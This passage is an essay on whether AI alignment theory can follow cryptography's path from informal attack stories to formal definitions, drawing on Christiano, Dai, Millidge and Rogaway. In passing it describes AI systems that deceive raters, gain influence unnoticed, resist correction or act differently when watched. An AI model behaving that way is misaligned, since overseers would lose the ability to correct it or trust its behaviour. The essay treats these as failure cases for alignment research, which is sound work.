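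It's unclear whether this makes the lag longer or shorter. Defeating a hostile superintelligence is probably harder than anything cryptographers have attempted, but preventing one from arising could be easier than defeating it. Christiano has compared a program that looks for ways to kill its author to badly insecure software, and feels that both result from avoidable mistakes. A critic replied that nobody can yet sketch a design that avoids the mistake. That is true, but we still don't know how hard such a design will be to find.

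### Christiano and Dai on early cryptography

Christiano made the comparison with cryptography when explaining his research method. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction. If he can, he changes the method and starts again. Training on human ratings fails, for example, because an AI could gain influence in ways the raters don't notice. Adding AI assistants to help the raters fails if the trained system knows something the assistants can't discover. He guessed there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell such a story.

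He wrote that early cryptographers similarly told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and that these stories gradually turned into formal definitions.

Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, said this comparison had made him much more pessimistic and asked Christiano why it hadn't had the same effect on him. Dai also asked whether Christiano would insist on something like a security proof before letting an AI become superintelligent, and what he would do if nobody could be confident in the definitions and assumptions.

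Christiano said he wasn't sure, and that he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists could easily describe possible attacks on practical systems, and the flaws remained because people didn't care enough about security. He suggested SSH as a test and guessed that somebody already knew of a significant weakness in its security proof. He also doubted that alignment resembled security closely enough for the comparison to matter much. He would want proofs where they were feasible, together with experiments designed to make the method fail.

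Christiano's guess about SSH was good, because the 2009 attack exploited something the 2002 proof left out. But experts study SSH closely and still took years to report the flaw in its message counting. This supports Dai, because it shows that some flaws are hard to see, rather than easy to see but neglected.

Christiano is right that a security proof was never meant to cover every attack, and that preventing an adversary from arising may be a different task from resisting one. Dai's question still matters because cryptographers refined their stories over decades while people used imperfect systems. A method with no known failure story could also give false comfort if it led companies to build more capable systems sooner.

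### Did practice usually come first?

A forecaster could also choose fields in which people succeeded in practice long before they had a theory. One comment on *Why Theorems* suggests gambling and central banking. The AI researcher Beren Millidge adds steam engines.

| Practice | Theory | What a failure usually cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling, since antiquity | Probability, from 1654 | Somebody's stake |
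| Central banking, since 1668 | Macroeconomics, from the 1930s | A financial crisis, at worst |
| Steam engines, since 1712 | Thermodynamics, from 1824 | A breakdown or a burst boiler |

These cases fit how AI is built quite well, because companies already make models that nobody fully understands. They fit AI safety only if people can survive the failures. A gambler can learn from experience that, at even odds, it is a good bet to throw a six in four rolls of a die (a 51.8 percent chance) and a bad bet to throw a double six in 24 rolls of two dice (49.1 percent). But the differences are so small that learning this takes thousands of games. If alignment belongs with these cases, safe methods will come from trial and error, and the lag from definition to use won't matter much.

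The comment also mentions the Enigma cipher, which Polish codebreakers first broke in 1932, 16 years before Shannon published his theory. Breaking a cipher is a poor comparison for providing a guarantee, because a codebreaker needs to find only one weakness, while a guarantee has to cover them all. The comment cites one exception, the theory of computation, which Gödel, Church and Turing worked out decades before the chips in today's computers existed.

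The contest between two cryptocurrency networks, Ethereum and Cardano, is a closer match. Ethereum's developers moved fast, and its users have lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures. A group that split off from Ethereum built Cardano to suit formal verification, but it is used far less. The comment concludes that a team may have to divide its attention between proofs and products, and that theory-driven teams may lose an arms race. It concedes that Ethereum had the advantage of being first.

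That advantage makes the contest weak evidence about the value of proofs, but it also makes the comparison worrying for alignment. A company with an unproven model could win most of the users before a safer model was ready, which would lengthen the time from a practical construction to default use. But Ethereum has always relied on theory too, through its elliptic-curve signatures, and its developers now want zero-knowledge proofs for the main network. A guarantee may therefore reach more users as a component of the leading product than as a rival's selling point.

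### Can a field advance without experiments?

Millidge argues that fields rarely get far by thought alone. Each step in an argument has too many possible next steps to explore, and small errors accumulate without experiments to correct them. If each step is 95 percent reliable, a 20-step argument is sound only about 36 percent of the time. Rival schools can then argue for decades without settling anything, as Millidge thinks happened in medicine and psychology. Millidge allows Einstein's physics as the main exception.

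Shannon's theorem and public-key cryptography are exceptions too. Others can check every step of a proof, so errors don't build up as they do in ordinary argument. Both fields also had something like experiments. Coding theorists could simulate a channel, and cryptographers could publish a scheme and wait for attacks.

However, experiments can't replace proofs when someone is looking for the weak point. *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* points out that people can test an optimization program by using it, but can't test a cipher that way, because nobody can anticipate the attacks it will face. Tests have the same limitation for an AI that behaves differently when watched.

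Millidge's argument therefore applies most strongly to the choice of definitions and assumptions, where alignment theory is weakest. A proof checker cannot check whether those describe a real network. The trained network is also more like a steam engine than a cipher, since people built it first and now have to find out how it works. Millidge recommends deliberately producing deception and similar faults in models too weak to be dangerous, and building a theory from the results. These experiments would probably help theorists more than compete with them, and could shorten the search for a definition.

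### How cryptographers learned to say what they wanted

The best reason to keep the comparison is that cryptography, like alignment, lacked a good definition. Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that formal definitions appeared quite abruptly in 1982, with Goldwasser and Micali's work. He admits that this simplifies the history. For example, Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it requires a key as long as the message.

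One of Rogaway's examples shows how a vague wish can become a definition. Suppose a program stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and we want the string to look random. An observer receives either one of the program's strings or a truly random one, and has to say which. The observer's advantage is

P(says "program" when it is the program's) − P(says "program" when it is random).

A program that turns 10 bits into 20 has only 1,024 possible outputs, out of about a million 20-bit strings. An observer who lists them all can tell the program's output from a random string with an advantage of 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. If the input were 100 bits, the list would be far too long to make. Cryptographers could define security without settling what randomness really is: the program is secure if no observer with a realistic amount of computing power gets more than a tiny advantage.

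The first definition of security usually has to be revised. *Psst---It's The Definition* says that Goldwasser and Micali won the Turing Award mostly for their definition of security, and that it still needed work. Their 1982 version did not cover an attacker who sends altered messages to the receiver and watches the reaction. By 1991 cryptographers had a definition that did, but web encryption didn't meet it, and in 1998 Bleichenbacher attacked web encryption in this way.

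The form of a definition also affects how long theory takes to reach practice. Early cryptographic definitions described what happens as keys grow without limit. Rogaway thinks this widened the gap between theorists and practitioners, who went to different conferences and ignored each other. Alignment theorists could avoid some of that delay by stating results for networks of the size people use.

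In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway argues that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and suspects that good ones could transform other fields. This is encouraging for alignment because it means someone could make a useful definition without first settling what human values are.

Diffie and Hellman published their paper on public-key cryptography in 1976, and the definition of secure encryption followed six years later. Agent foundations still has no accepted definition of alignment after more than a decade. One difference is that cryptographers could use complexity theory, which already gave them a precise way to say that a task was too hard for an attacker. There is no equally mature theory of what trained networks learn, and a good definition of alignment may have to wait for one.
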